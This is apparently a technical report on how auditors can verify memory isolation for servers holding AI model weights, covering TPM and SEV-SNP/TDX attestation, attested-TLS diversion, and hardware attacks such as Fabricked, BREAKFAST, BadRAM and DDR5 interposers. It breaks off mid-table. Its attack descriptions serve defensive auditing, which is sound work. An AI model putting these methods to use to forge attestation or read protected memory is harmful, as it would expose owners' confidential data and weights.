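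The measurements go into registers 17 and above, which contain all ones after an ordinary restart. A late launch first sets them to zero, and the TPM accepts that reset only over a channel that ordinary software cannot use. A verifier who replays the late-launch log from zero and gets the signed value therefore knows that a late launch took place, whatever the UEFI did beforehand.

With this, identifying the running hypervisor or kernel depends on much less closed code, but the firmware still affects isolation. The new software still gets its description of the IOMMUs from ACPI tables that the UEFI wrote, although Intel's module checks the DMAR table and passes on a copy. The memory layout set by the firmware also remains in effect.

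The system management handlers also remain in place after the launch and can still access host memory. Intel and AMD have both added ways to report on them. Intel supplies a signed module that examines the handlers' environment and lists the memory and hardware registers they can reach. AMD supplies a signed supervisor that runs the board maker's handlers with reduced privileges. The verifier then judges a list of permissions instead of code it cannot read, and that list is much closer to what an auditor wants to know.

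These reports matter mainly on servers without confidential VMs. Intel and AMD introduced them largely for business PCs, and the owner of the example server would have to ask Dell whether the server supports them.

### The SEV-SNP report

A confidential VM's owner gets evidence from the PSP instead. The VM requests an attestation report of about 1 KB, which the PSP signs. Asad and colleagues describe version 5 of the report format.

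The PSP measures a guest VM by building a SHA-384 launch digest, much as a TPM extends a register. For each page it loads into the VM, it hashes together the previous digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. The same code at a different address therefore gives a different digest. When the host passes a Linux kernel directly to the VM, the digest usually covers the VM's own UEFI, the kernel, its initial file system, its command line and the processor's initial state. It does not cover files that the VM mounts later or code that it downloads.

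The digest covers OVMF, an open-source UEFI that runs inside the VM, but not the closed UEFI that started the server.

One bit in the VM's policy records whether the owner allowed debugging. If it is set, the host can have the PSP decrypt the VM's memory, so a model provider has to refuse the key to any VM with debugging allowed. Other policy bits can require ciphertext hiding, which keeps the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory, and can block the hypervisor's commands for moving pages.

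**Firmware versions.** The report contains four sets of version numbers: those running now, those used to derive the signing key, the minimum to which the machine can roll back, and those running when the VM launched. Each set covers the PSP's boot loader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. Newer processors add a fifth component, so a verifier that assumes the old layout can misread the numbers.

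These versions are better evidence than the one in the kernel log because the PSP derives its signing key from them and from secrets in the chip. This protection fails if the secrets are extracted. Researchers have extracted them from first-generation SEV-SNP processors and could then forge reports. Version 5 of the report format also records which security fixes were active at launch and which are active now.

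The platform flags show whether each of the host's cores runs two threads, whether ciphertext hiding is active, whether Trusted I/O is enabled, and whether the PSP completed a check for memory aliases at boot. An alias is a second address for the same memory cell. BadRAM, an attack developed by researchers, used aliases to get around the RMP. The Trusted I/O flag does not show which devices use the feature.

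### The TDX quote

Intel's equivalent, the TDX quote, is signed by a different component. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists the PSP's firmware as the signer on AMD and the quoting enclave, a protected program on the main processor, as the signer on Intel.

| Subject | SEV-SNP report | TDX quote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guest's first contents | Launch digest | Build-time measurement |
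| Software the guest loads later | No field | Four registers that the guest can extend |
| Debugging | Policy bit | Attribute bit |
| Vendor's protective code | Version numbers | Version numbers, plus a hash of the TDX module |
| Platform flags | In the report | Partly in the processor's certificate |
| Data chosen by the guest | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Host UEFI | No field | No field |
| Host IOMMU | No field | No field |

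The four extendable registers are an advantage for a long-running AI service, because software in the VM can record a hash of the weights or the serving program when it loads them. A VM under SEV-SNP needs a virtual TPM to do this, which can run at a higher privilege level inside the same VM.

A signed quote is also only as sound as the platform's initialization. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* included the initialization phase in its analysis of TDX, which earlier work had left out. With that phase included, the integrity, freshness and secrecy properties failed if a user trusted only the components that Intel says they must.

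### What the processor's evidence leaves out

For a question about memory isolation, the missing fields are at least as important as the ones in the report. Neither format contains:

- a hash of the host's UEFI or of its saved settings;
- the state of the host's IOMMU, including which pages each device can reach;
- the ACS and ATS settings on the PCIe switches;
- the system management handlers, the hypervisor or the host's kernel;
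- the BMC's firmware;
- the state of the GPU, which signs a report of its own;
- the name of the company that has the machine, or its location.

AMD and Intel deliberately left most of these out because the VM's owner should not have to trust the host. That reasoning fails if the host's UEFI can interfere with the protection itself, and the Fabricked attack starts with such interference.

A genuine SEV-SNP report suggests that the host's IOMMU was on and not in pass-through mode, because the PSP must have initialized SEV-SNP and mainline Linux refuses to enable it otherwise. But an auditor who distrusts the operator cannot assume that the host runs a mainline kernel. The inference also covers only the VM's private pages. If a BlueField-3 had an IOMMU table that mapped all of the host's memory, that mapping would not appear in the report.

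### Joining host and guest evidence

A TPM quote covers the host's firmware, and an SEV-SNP report covers the VM. A dishonest operator could take the quote from a clean server and the report from a compromised one. The verifier therefore has to confirm that both came from the same boot of the same machine.

The report has a field for data from the hypervisor, but putting a hash of the TPM quote there would not prove that the quote came from the same server, because the operator controls the hypervisor and could use a quote from any server. The 64 bytes that the VM supplies have a similar problem, because the VM can get the host's quote only through the host.

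A safer method uses the identities of the two chips:

1. Before the server goes into use, someone the auditor trusts records its processor's chip ID and its TPM's certificate as a pair.
2. The verifier asks for a TPM quote with a fresh random number.
3. After the quote arrives, the verifier asks the VM for an SEV-SNP report with a second number.
4. After the report arrives, it asks for another TPM quote with a third.
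5. It checks that both chips match the recorded pair, that both quotes contain the expected registers, and that the TPM's count of restarts has not changed between them.

If everything agrees, the host that booted the expected firmware was still running when the VM requested its report. The method depends on the TPM still being on the same board, and it has every weakness of measured boot. It also needs a report signed with the individual chip's key. Some cloud providers use a different AMD key, whose certificate omits the chip ID so that customers cannot identify particular machines.

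For the example server, the combined evidence would identify the Dell UEFI, the PSP firmware and the VM's software. It would cover the IOMMU only indirectly, through the UEFI's hash and, if the operator measures them, the host kernel and its command line. A measured command line would at least show whether it included `iommu=pt`.

### Diversion of attested connections

The verifier also has to receive the evidence over a connection to the right machine. Software usually protects connections with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, which uses a certificate to tie a server's name to its key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so a model provider can check the VM before sending it a decryption key.

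*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that two designs had replaced the certificate with the report instead of using both. These were Intel's RA-TLS and TLS-a, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The client learned that it had reached genuine hardware running the right software, but not whose hardware it was. According to slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source conference, this is because no public certificate confirms the server's identity and the launch measurement does not include the server's hostname.

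An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to another server that runs the same software. If that server's hardware is sound, the model provider's key still ends up inside a protected VM, but perhaps in a building where the attacker can work on the machine undisturbed. The attack is worse if the attacker already has the attestation key of any one machine in the world, because they can then divert the connection to that machine, sign any report and read whatever arrives. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) defines a diversion attack as this second case.

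Sardar and colleagues tested the designs with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of messages that break a stated goal. The attacker in the model controls the network and may obtain keys. The model assumes that the verifier has correct reference values and that the hardware generates its claims correctly. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) lists the results for eleven goals and for five possible repairs to TLS-a.

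| Goal | RA-TLS | TLS-a | Best repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody altered the evidence | Met | Met | Met |
| The evidence is fresh | Failed | Met | Met |
| The attacker does not know the keys in use (three goals) | Met | Met | Met |
| The client has reached the intended server (two goals) | Failed | Failed | Met |
| The evidence belongs to this connection (three levels) | Failed | Failed | Two of three met |
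| Both sides agree on all parameters | Failed | Failed | Met |

RA-TLS met four goals and TLS-a met five. All five repairs restored server authentication by giving the machine a certified long-term key, so an attacker would have to break that particular machine. None met the last level of the connection goals, which concerns the keys that encrypt the application's data.

These results are about models, so they hold even if nobody has diverted a real customer's connection. The IETF document overstates the case when it describes the attacks as practically exploited in TEE.fail, Wiretap.fail and BadRAM. In those three, researchers demonstrated how to extract keys or defeat the protection with physical access, which gives an attacker the compromised machine that a diversion needs. BadRAM also became public in December 2024, before the diversion attacks reached the IETF.

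### Relay attacks and the standards response

The researchers reported diversion attacks to the IETF's TLS working group in February 2025. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a talk on the work, Sardar says that participants at the IETF, its research counterpart and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, acknowledged the attacks. The charter of the IETF's newer working group on attested connections includes formal analysis.

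Follow-up work found a separate problem, the relay attack, in which a client accepts a report from a genuine VM while connected to the attacker's machine. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examined seven ways of tying a report to a connection during connection setup. None tied the report to the keys that protect the application's data, even with diversion already fixed.

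One of the seven is the method Asad and colleagues recommend for SEV-SNP, in which the VM puts a hash of its public TLS key in the report. This works as long as the matching private key never leaves the VM. The report cannot prove that, because the PSP signs the 64 bytes without interpreting them. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, the generation in the example server. An instruction that generates random numbers could return poor values and still signal success. A VM might then generate a guessable key, although nobody has shown this in an attested TLS product.

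The consequences for vendors and standards came mostly in 2026:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 March | Publication of CVE-2026-33697 for Cocos AI, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10 |
| 22 July | Archiving of the Confidential Computing Consortium's vulnerable implementation |
| 23 July | Withdrawal of the TLS-a draft by its authors |
| 29 July | First advisory from Edgeless Systems |
| 4 September | Move by Privasys to attestation after the connection is set up |

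Sardar and colleagues consider the implementations from Edgeless Systems and Meta still vulnerable. They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, citing a score of 7.5 compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. The comparison is shaky because different organizations assign these scores. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) describes an attack that needs an extracted TLS key and rates the attack's complexity as high. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026), an earlier version of the document, is a submitted draft with no further formal standing at the IETF.

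No finished standard replaces TLS-a. Sardar's group proposes sending the attestation report after the connection is established, and is still analysing that design. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the VM instead proves that it generated the session's temporary key, and the client's data is held back until the check succeeds. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proves which organization a machine belongs to, on the theory that diverting a connection is dangerous only when it leads to a place where someone can attack the hardware.

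A model provider that knows its customers' servers already has a simpler defence against diversion. It can list their chip IDs and release keys only for reports signed by those chips, so a signing key stolen from any other machine is useless. But the list does not protect against an attack on a listed machine, and a customer who keeps the machine on their own premises has physical access to it.

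## Experiments that misconfigure the platform to see whether its checks notice

A signed attestation report is only as reliable as the checks the processor makes before it starts protecting a VM. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX treat the board firmware and the hypervisor as untrusted, but this software configures much of the hardware they depend on. AMD's PSP and Intel's signed modules therefore have to verify that configuration before they turn the protection on.

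Researchers test these checks by acting as a dishonest host. They misconfigure part of the platform, turn on the protection and observe how the machine responds.

| Response to the wrong setting | What it indicates |
| --- | --- |
| The processor refuses to start the protection | A check caught the change |
| The protection starts, but the report differs | A verifier can catch the change |
| The protection starts, the report looks normal, and the host can read or alter the VM | A check is missing |
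| The protection starts, the report looks normal, and the host gains nothing | Unclear: the change may be harmless, or nobody has found a use for it yet |

The experiment also needs a comparison run. Before forging a report in their Fabricked study, Schlüter and colleagues booted a modified VM image without the attack. The report showed a different measurement from the original image's, as it should. When they repeated the test with the attack, the measurements matched, so they knew the attack was responsible.

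### How Fabricked made the PSP's writes disappear

An EPYC processor consists of several small chips in one package. AMD's Infinity Fabric connects them and routes each request to main memory or to a device, using separate rules for memory and devices. The PSP writes the main-memory rules before the main cores start. The UEFI writes the device rules because the board maker knows which devices the board has. It should then send the PSP a request to lock those rules.

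Schlüter and colleagues studied what happens when a malicious UEFI leaves the device rules unlocked. Their attacker controls the UEFI and the hypervisor but has no physical access. They used the ASRock board with a Zen 5 EPYC 9135 whose firmware they had analysed. With the rules unlocked, they could change them from Linux, but most of the changes they tried were useless to an attacker.

| Attempted change | Response |
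| --- | --- |
| Rewrite the main-memory rules | The registers kept their old values at every stage tested |
| Divert a core's requests for main memory | No effect |
| Send device requests into main memory | The machine crashed and restarted |
| Divert the IOMMU's reads of the RMP | The IOMMU blocked the network card's requests |
| Divert the PSP's writes to the RMP | The writes disappeared, and SEV-SNP started anyway |

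The fourth attempt failed safely. No device answered the diverted reads, so the IOMMU received all ones, which it treats as a refusal.

The fifth broke the protection. When Linux asks the PSP to start SEV-SNP, the PSP writes the RMP's initial contents to main memory. The altered rules sent those writes to addresses where no device responded, and the fabric discarded them. SEV-SNP initialization still succeeded, but the RMP in main memory kept whatever the hypervisor had put there beforehand.

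The RMP entries for the pages that hold the table itself normally stop the hypervisor from changing it. Because the hypervisor now supplied the table's initial contents, it could set these entries to allow its own writes and keep control of the table.

On the example server, the kernel log would probably still show that SEV-SNP is enabled and that the RMP is 8 GiB, since neither line depends on the table's contents. If the PSP had read the table back in this experiment, it should have received all ones instead of its own entries.

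### Debug access and forged reports

The team used control of the RMP in two attacks. The first, based on an idea from an earlier Google review of SEV-SNP, turned on debugging for a VM whose owner had forbidden it. The PSP keeps each VM's policy in an encrypted page, and only the RMP stops the hypervisor from overwriting that page. The hypervisor could change the encrypted policy but could not choose the decrypted result, so each attempt had an even chance of setting the debug bit.

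Over 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. If each attempt had an even chance of success, the expected average would be two attempts. The longest run took 21 attempts, and chance alone would produce a run that long in only about one in a thousand repetitions of the whole experiment. Some attempts may have failed for another reason. Either way, the VM could not detect the failed attempts, and an owner who had checked the report before the attack would have seen debugging turned off.

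The second attack forged the attestation by replacing the VM's launch measurement, which is also stored in the encrypted page. The team booted a genuine image, saved its encrypted measurement, and later copied it into the page of a VM running a different image. Every time, the PSP then signed a report with the genuine image's measurement. A model provider relying on that measurement would have released the decryption key for the weights to software of the attacker's choice.

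### Why the PSP's checks missed it

Schlüter and colleagues identified two root causes:

- The PSP did not verify that the UEFI had locked the device rules.
- The fabric applied the device rules to the PSP's memory requests before the main-memory rules, which it did not do for requests from the main cores.

The PSP built a map of the machine's addresses and checked that the RMP lay in main memory and did not overlap any device. The attack changed the routing directly, so the map no longer matched where requests went. Locking the routing rules alone is not enough, because a malicious UEFI could create the overlap first and then lock it. The researchers therefore proposed that the PSP confirm the lock, or set it itself, and then rebuild its map. They also wanted the hardware to route the PSP's memory requests by the main-memory rules, but could not tell whether that would require a new processor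 generation.

### Disclosure and AMD's fix

The team reported the flaw on 3 August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it on 14 August. AMD sent corrected firmware for the EPYC 9005 series to server makers on 26 November and for older series in December. It published the flaw as CVE-2025-54510 in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* on 14 April 2026.

Customers therefore had no public reason to demand the new firmware for more than four months after its release. The researchers had told only AMD and left the company to coordinate the patches. They noted that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw first to patch it, even though they may be the attackers in confidential computing's threat model.

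AMD described the flaw as a missing lock verification in the PSP's firmware, so the fix appears to address the first root cause. AMD's description mentions "some Zen 5-based products", but its list of fixes includes the EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* took this as a sign that more products are exposed. Schlüter and colleagues did not test those generations, so AMD's list is the main evidence that they are affected. AMD also gave the flaw a severity score of 5.9 on the assumption that it causes no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that read a VM's memory.

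A verifier can check for this fix by requiring a minimum SEV-SNP security version in the attestation report, which AMD gives as 5 for the EPYC 9005 series. This check should work even if the host forges measurements, because Fabricked replaces the VM's measurement but not the version numbers that the signing key depends on.

NVIDIA's profile for the example server is less useful here, because the vulnerable test machine's SEV-SNP firmware met the profile's minimum version. An operator should ask Dell which firmware release contains AMD's TurinPI 1.0.0.8 package, the first to include the fix.

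### BREAKFAST and the IOMMU's own checks

Fabricked needs an altered UEFI, which a sound TPM quote could expose. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that works from the hypervisor alone.

The processor package contains small internal devices, such as the power controller, and the hypervisor can choose the addresses at which they respond. The researchers moved one of these devices onto addresses that the PSP treated as main memory, then had the PSP copy data there. The PSP's checks passed, but the data went to the device. The main cores lack the privilege to make this write themselves, so the attack relies on the PSP, which has the highest privilege on the chip. This is a confused deputy attack, in which a privileged component uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

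The researchers used these writes to reach the processor's internal control network and switch off the IOMMU's RMP checks. Any device the hypervisor controlled could then read and write a confidential VM's private memory. They confirmed this by having a device change a counter inside a VM. They used a GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card for the full attacks.

| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Time to switch off the IOMMU's RMP checks | 133 ms on average over 1,024 runs |
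| Turning on debugging | Success in all 100,000 runs, after 2.04 attempts and 3.2 ms on average |
| Replacing the launch measurement | Success every time, in 1.1 ms on average |

The attack worked on a Zen 5 EPYC 9135 and a Zen 4 EPYC 9124, on boards from two manufacturers.

This result is more troubling than Fabricked for anyone checking an IOMMU. The PSP had set up the IOMMU's checks correctly, but the hypervisor later removed them. The IOMMU's translation tables are a separate mechanism, so an auditor who walked them would probably have seen nothing unusual. A test that made a device try to access a private page would have exposed the change, but only if the auditor ran it after the checks were removed. A dishonest operator could wait for the auditor to leave and then remove the protection in a fraction of a second.

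Giersfeld and colleagues traced the attack to three weaknesses. The PSP used its full privilege for requests that did not need it, the hypervisor could change the internal devices' addresses, and the hardware sent requests meant for main memory to a device. They suggested that the PSP lock the devices' addresses early in the boot, before any untrusted code runs, and check them against its own map. The lock would have to cover undocumented devices too, because the public lists may be incomplete.

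The *BreakFAST* team told AMD about its findings on 26 September 2025 and agreed to keep them private until 12 May 2026, according to the project's page (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026). In its May bulletin, AMD (2026) attributed two vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972, to missing lock protection. It scored the second at 8.5 and warned that the flaw could let an attacker run code on the PSP.

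On the EPYC 9005 series, the package that fixes Fabricked also fixes BREAKFAST. But on 24 September 2026, AMD removed from the bulletin the attestation values that a verifier could have used to confirm the BREAKFAST fix, and gave no reason in the revision note. A model provider can still require the minimum version for Fabricked, which would probably exclude machines without either fix, but AMD no longer publishes a value to support that inference.

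### RMPocalypse and BadRAM

Two earlier attacks also got around the RMP. One of them, RMPocalypse, came from ETH Zurich, which also produced Fabricked and BREAKFAST. It exploited a circular dependency in the table's setup. The RMP is supposed to protect all sensitive memory, including itself, but it can't until the PSP has finished filling it in. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes a flaw that let the main cores control parts of the table during this interval. Corrupting one entry was enough to undo the rest of the protection.

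The project's page, *RMPocalypse* (2025), states that the attack affected every processor generation with SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5. According to a notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing (2025), AMD reproduced the problem and attributed it to a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations. The corrected firmware for the EPYC 9005 series is TurinPI 1.0.0.6 (GCVE, *CVE-2025-0033*, 2025). Fabricked was fixed in a later release, so a verifier who requires at least that release should normally get both fixes.

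BadRAM exploited the firmware's failure to check the memory size reported by a small chip on each memory module. If the chip reports twice the module's real size, two addresses can lead to the same memory cell, as Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3015, December 2024* explains. The hypervisor can then use the second address to change memory that the RMP protects under the first. SecurityWeek put the cost of the equipment at about $10.

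The attacker doesn't always need to open the server. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* (2024) lists two other routes, which are privileged software on a machine whose memory modules allow changes to their size data, and control over firmware updates. AMD recommended memory modules that lock this data. It also added a boot-time check for duplicate addresses and a flag in the attestation report that shows the check finished and found none. The researchers verified that the updates worked.

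| Attack | Assumption that failed | Correction | What a verifier can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM | Memory modules report their true size | Search for duplicate addresses at boot | A dedicated flag in the report |
| RMPocalypse | Nobody can write to the RMP while the PSP fills it in | Firmware update for the race condition | Firmware version, as indirect evidence |
| Fabricked | The UEFI has locked the device routing | Firmware update for the missing lock check | Minimum SEV-SNP version in the report |
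| BREAKFAST | Internal devices stay at their proper addresses | Firmware update for the missing lock protection | No published value since September 2026 |

BadRAM's flag is the most informative of these because it records the outcome of a test on the machine itself, whereas a version number shows only that its firmware should contain the check.

### StackWarp and simultaneous multithreading

A VM's safety can depend on an ordinary performance setting such as simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets each processor core run two threads that share some circuits. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented setting that lets a hypervisor on one thread shift the stack pointer of a confidential VM on the other. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its temporary data and return addresses. They used this to recover a private key, bypass a password check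 for remote login, and gain higher privileges inside a VM in two ways.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that leaving SMT on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity. A VM's owner can forbid SMT in the VM's policy, which the report reflects, but turning SMT off would cut the example server from 256 threads to 128. The owner can now require corrected microcode instead. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* (2026) gives a minimum microcode value for the report, which is 51 in hexadecimal for the standard EPYC 9005 chips.

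AMD rated the flaw, CVE-2025-29943, at only 3.2 on one version of the severity scale and 4.6 on another. These scores assume a limited loss of integrity, while the researchers described the flaw as a full break. A verifier who chooses required fixes by severity score alone might therefore leave this one out.

### Devices on the memory bus

An attacker with a few minutes at the machine can interfere with memory directly by installing an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The board captures only encrypted data, but SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An attacker who records enough traffic can recognize repeated values and build a dictionary of what they mean.

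TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used an interposer only to read traffic. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of its equipment at under $1,000, whereas earlier estimates for such a setup were about $170,000. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from TDX and from SEV-SNP, even with ciphertext hiding turned on. That protection didn't prevent the attack because an interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires rather than through software. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) quotes a press account according to which the attack takes three minutes and also requires compromising the operating system's kernel.

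Stolen attestation keys can also undermine NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs* (2025).

Battering RAM used a cheaper, active interposer to get around the kind of check AMD added after BadRAM. The device behaves normally while the server boots. According to the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025), it makes two addresses lead to the same memory later, after the usual alias checks have stopped. The flag in an AMD report would presumably still show a completed check, since it records only what the PSP found at boot. The researchers read and changed memory protected by SGX, Intel's older technology for isolating parts of a program, and falsified attestation under SEV-SNP. The attack works only on DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News (2025), so it does not apply to the example server, which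 uses DDR5.

DDRop brought active attacks to DDR5 in September 2026. Its interposer discards selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if they were current. The old data still decrypt correctly, and neither SEV-SNP nor TDX checks that memory holds the latest value written to it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) attributed the missing check to the large amount of memory these designs have to cover.

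The attack on TDX resembles Fabricked. When Intel's trusted module sets up a new page table for a VM, it first writes empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps data the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's own VM can then map any physical address. The researchers read another VM's memory, turned on its debug mode and overwrote a launch measurement. They demonstrated the memory read and the debug-mode change only in TDX's default memory-integrity mode.

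| Attack | Memory | Cost of interposer or setup | Access needed | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Brief physical access and a compromised kernel | Keys extracted from TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Physical access and privileged software | SGX memory read and changed; SEV-SNP attestation falsified |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Under $200 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | TDX memory read and changed; launch measurement overwritten |

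### The vendors' position on physical attacks

AMD does not dispute these results, but it declined to fix the aliasing attack or TEE.fail, saying that physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. It addressed the aliasing attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (September 2025), a notice whose date and credits match Battering RAM, and TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel took the same position in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), which identifies the affected platforms as the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6.

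AMD has not applied this boundary strictly. It fixed BadRAM, probably because privileged software could sometimes carry out that attack without physical access. AMD's bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the PSP that AMD called out of scope but mitigated anyway. The bulletin points verifiers to bit 5 of the attestation report's platform flags, the same bit that shows the alias check for BadRAM.

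When the customer keeps the server on its own premises, the exclusion covers the model provider's most obvious attacker, the customer, and the equipment costs almost nothing compared with what the weights are worth. Requiring the latest firmware does not help much, because an attacker can use a key stolen from a fully updated machine to sign reports with current version numbers. The provider has to rely on physical measures such as locked cages, tamper seals and cameras, and someone other than the customer has to control them.

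### Checks that nobody has tested

A successful misconfiguration experiment proves that a particular check was missing, but it doesn't show how many others are. New cases kept appearing on AMD's platform. In its February bulletin, AMD (2026) listed CVE-2025-29939, another flaw that let a privileged attacker write to the RMP during initialization. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) then found in *STALEUS* that a hypervisor could change how the PSP's requests interact with the processor's caches. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* explains that the PSP may then read outdated data from main memory and lose the VM's recent changes. The researchers were again able to read and write inside a fully attested VM.

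Together with RMPocalypse, Fabricked and BREAKFAST, that makes five publicly known flaws in the RMP's setup or the PSP's access to memory in less than a year. There are probably more, especially since Giersfeld and colleagues could explore only part of the system. They found six internal devices in AMD's published material and worked out how to use two of them. Their first tests of the other four were inconclusive, partly for lack of documentation. They also left most of the control network's settings alone, because some might control voltage regulators and changing them could damage the machine.

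There is much less evidence of this kind for Intel. Schlüter and colleagues could not repeat their study there because Intel's checks are undocumented. Giersfeld and colleagues had the same difficulty with Intel's management engine and could not tell whether untrusted software can redirect the engine's requests.

Failed attacks also provide useful but limited evidence. In the Fabricked study, every attempt to change the main-memory rules failed, which showed that the lock on those rules worked on one board with one firmware version. The next update could alter that lock. An operator with a spare server could have the same experiments repeated after each update to confirm that the machine now rejects the settings it once accepted. This would test for the known failures directly, whereas a version number only implies that AMD has fixed them.

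## Evidence about isolation in GPUs and other accelerators

SEV-SNP and TDX protect the weights only until the driver transfers them to the GPU. Asad and colleagues place every device attached over PCIe outside SEV-SNP's trust boundary, so a sound report from the PSP is no evidence about what happens on the GPU, and that evidence has to come from the GPU itself. NVIDIA introduced a confidential-computing mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell, the generation in the example server.

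### Protected GPU memory

In confidential mode, the GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected region for weights, code and working data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives 90% as an example. The host normally reaches the GPU over PCIe through windows in the host's address space, one for the GPU's control registers and another for its memory. In confidential mode, a firewall on the card hides most of the registers and blocks the host from the protected region.

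The GPU also blocks a compute unit from accessing anything outside the protected memory region once the unit has used memory inside it, so a GPU program can't write the weights directly to an unprotected page. Data move in and out of the region through copy engines, circuits that encrypt outgoing data and decrypt and check incoming data.

On the H100, data in the protected region are plaintext, and the firewall is the only barrier around them. An attacker would have to open the chip package to tap the memory, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes that attack. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 cards, which the example server uses, encrypt traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The weights on that server should then be plaintext only inside the GPU. The independent studies of this mode used H100s, so they did not test that encryption.

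The host controls whether confidential mode is on. The card stores the setting and applies it at the next reset, so a dishonest operator can turn the mode off before assigning the GPU to a VM. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also describes a developer mode that keeps the encryption but opens the performance counters, which can reveal what a program is doing. In full confidential mode, the GPU closes these counters and its hardware debugging port, and it limits the BMC to basic information about the card's health.

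### Keys for the encrypted transfers

When the driver in the VM starts, it opens a session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The driver and GPU exchange values that let them both compute a shared secret, which a host that only watches the exchange cannot compute. They then derive a separate key for each type of traffic.

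| Part of the H100 | Job | Keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU System Processor | Manages the card | 6 |
| SEC2 | Checks signed commands and decrypts incoming data | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Move data in two directions for programs and for the kernel | 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 |

The total is 44 keys. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of confidential VMs with H100s on Google Cloud, also reports 44 active keys, in a store with room for 112. Both counts describe the driver's side of the connection, so they confirm how the driver organizes its keys but not what the closed firmware does with them.

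The transfers use 256-bit AES encryption with a tag that exposes any change to the data. Each side keeps its own message counter and uses it in the encryption. If the host replays an old message, the receiver's counter no longer matches, so decryption fails.

A key can encrypt only a limited number of messages safely. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe software that replaces keys automatically, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list no key replacement for Blackwell or for Hopper's multi-GPU mode. NVIDIA warns that in Hopper's multi-GPU mode, an attacker who controls the host could collect ciphertext and try to break it, and advises restarting the VM to get new keys. An auditor of the example server should ask which driver release it runs and how long its VMs stay up.

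### One verification, step by step

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the 2026 follow-up by Gu's team, describes how a VM checks a newly assigned H100 GPU before loading the weights.

1. Verification software in the VM collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the two for its device identity and its attestation key. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
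2. The software replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It checks every signature and asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. It requests a report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the card's boot firmware.
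4. It uses those versions to download two reference manifests, signed lists of the hashes NVIDIA expects, and checks their signatures too.
5. It compares the report's measurements with the lists. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.
6. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to "ready", and the driver starts accepting work.

NVIDIA burns the device identity key into each chip during manufacture. The GPU derives the attestation key from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware should produce a different key. The VM can compare the measurements with the reference hashes itself or send the attestation report to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which returns a signed verdict. The service is convenient but adds little independent assurance, since NVIDIA also issues the certificates and the reference hashes.

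The checks establish different things:

| Result | Type | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid certificate chain | Identity | NVIDIA made this GPU |
| No revoked certificate | Identity | NVIDIA still vouches for the GPU and its keys |
| Valid signature on the report | Identity | The report came from this GPU |
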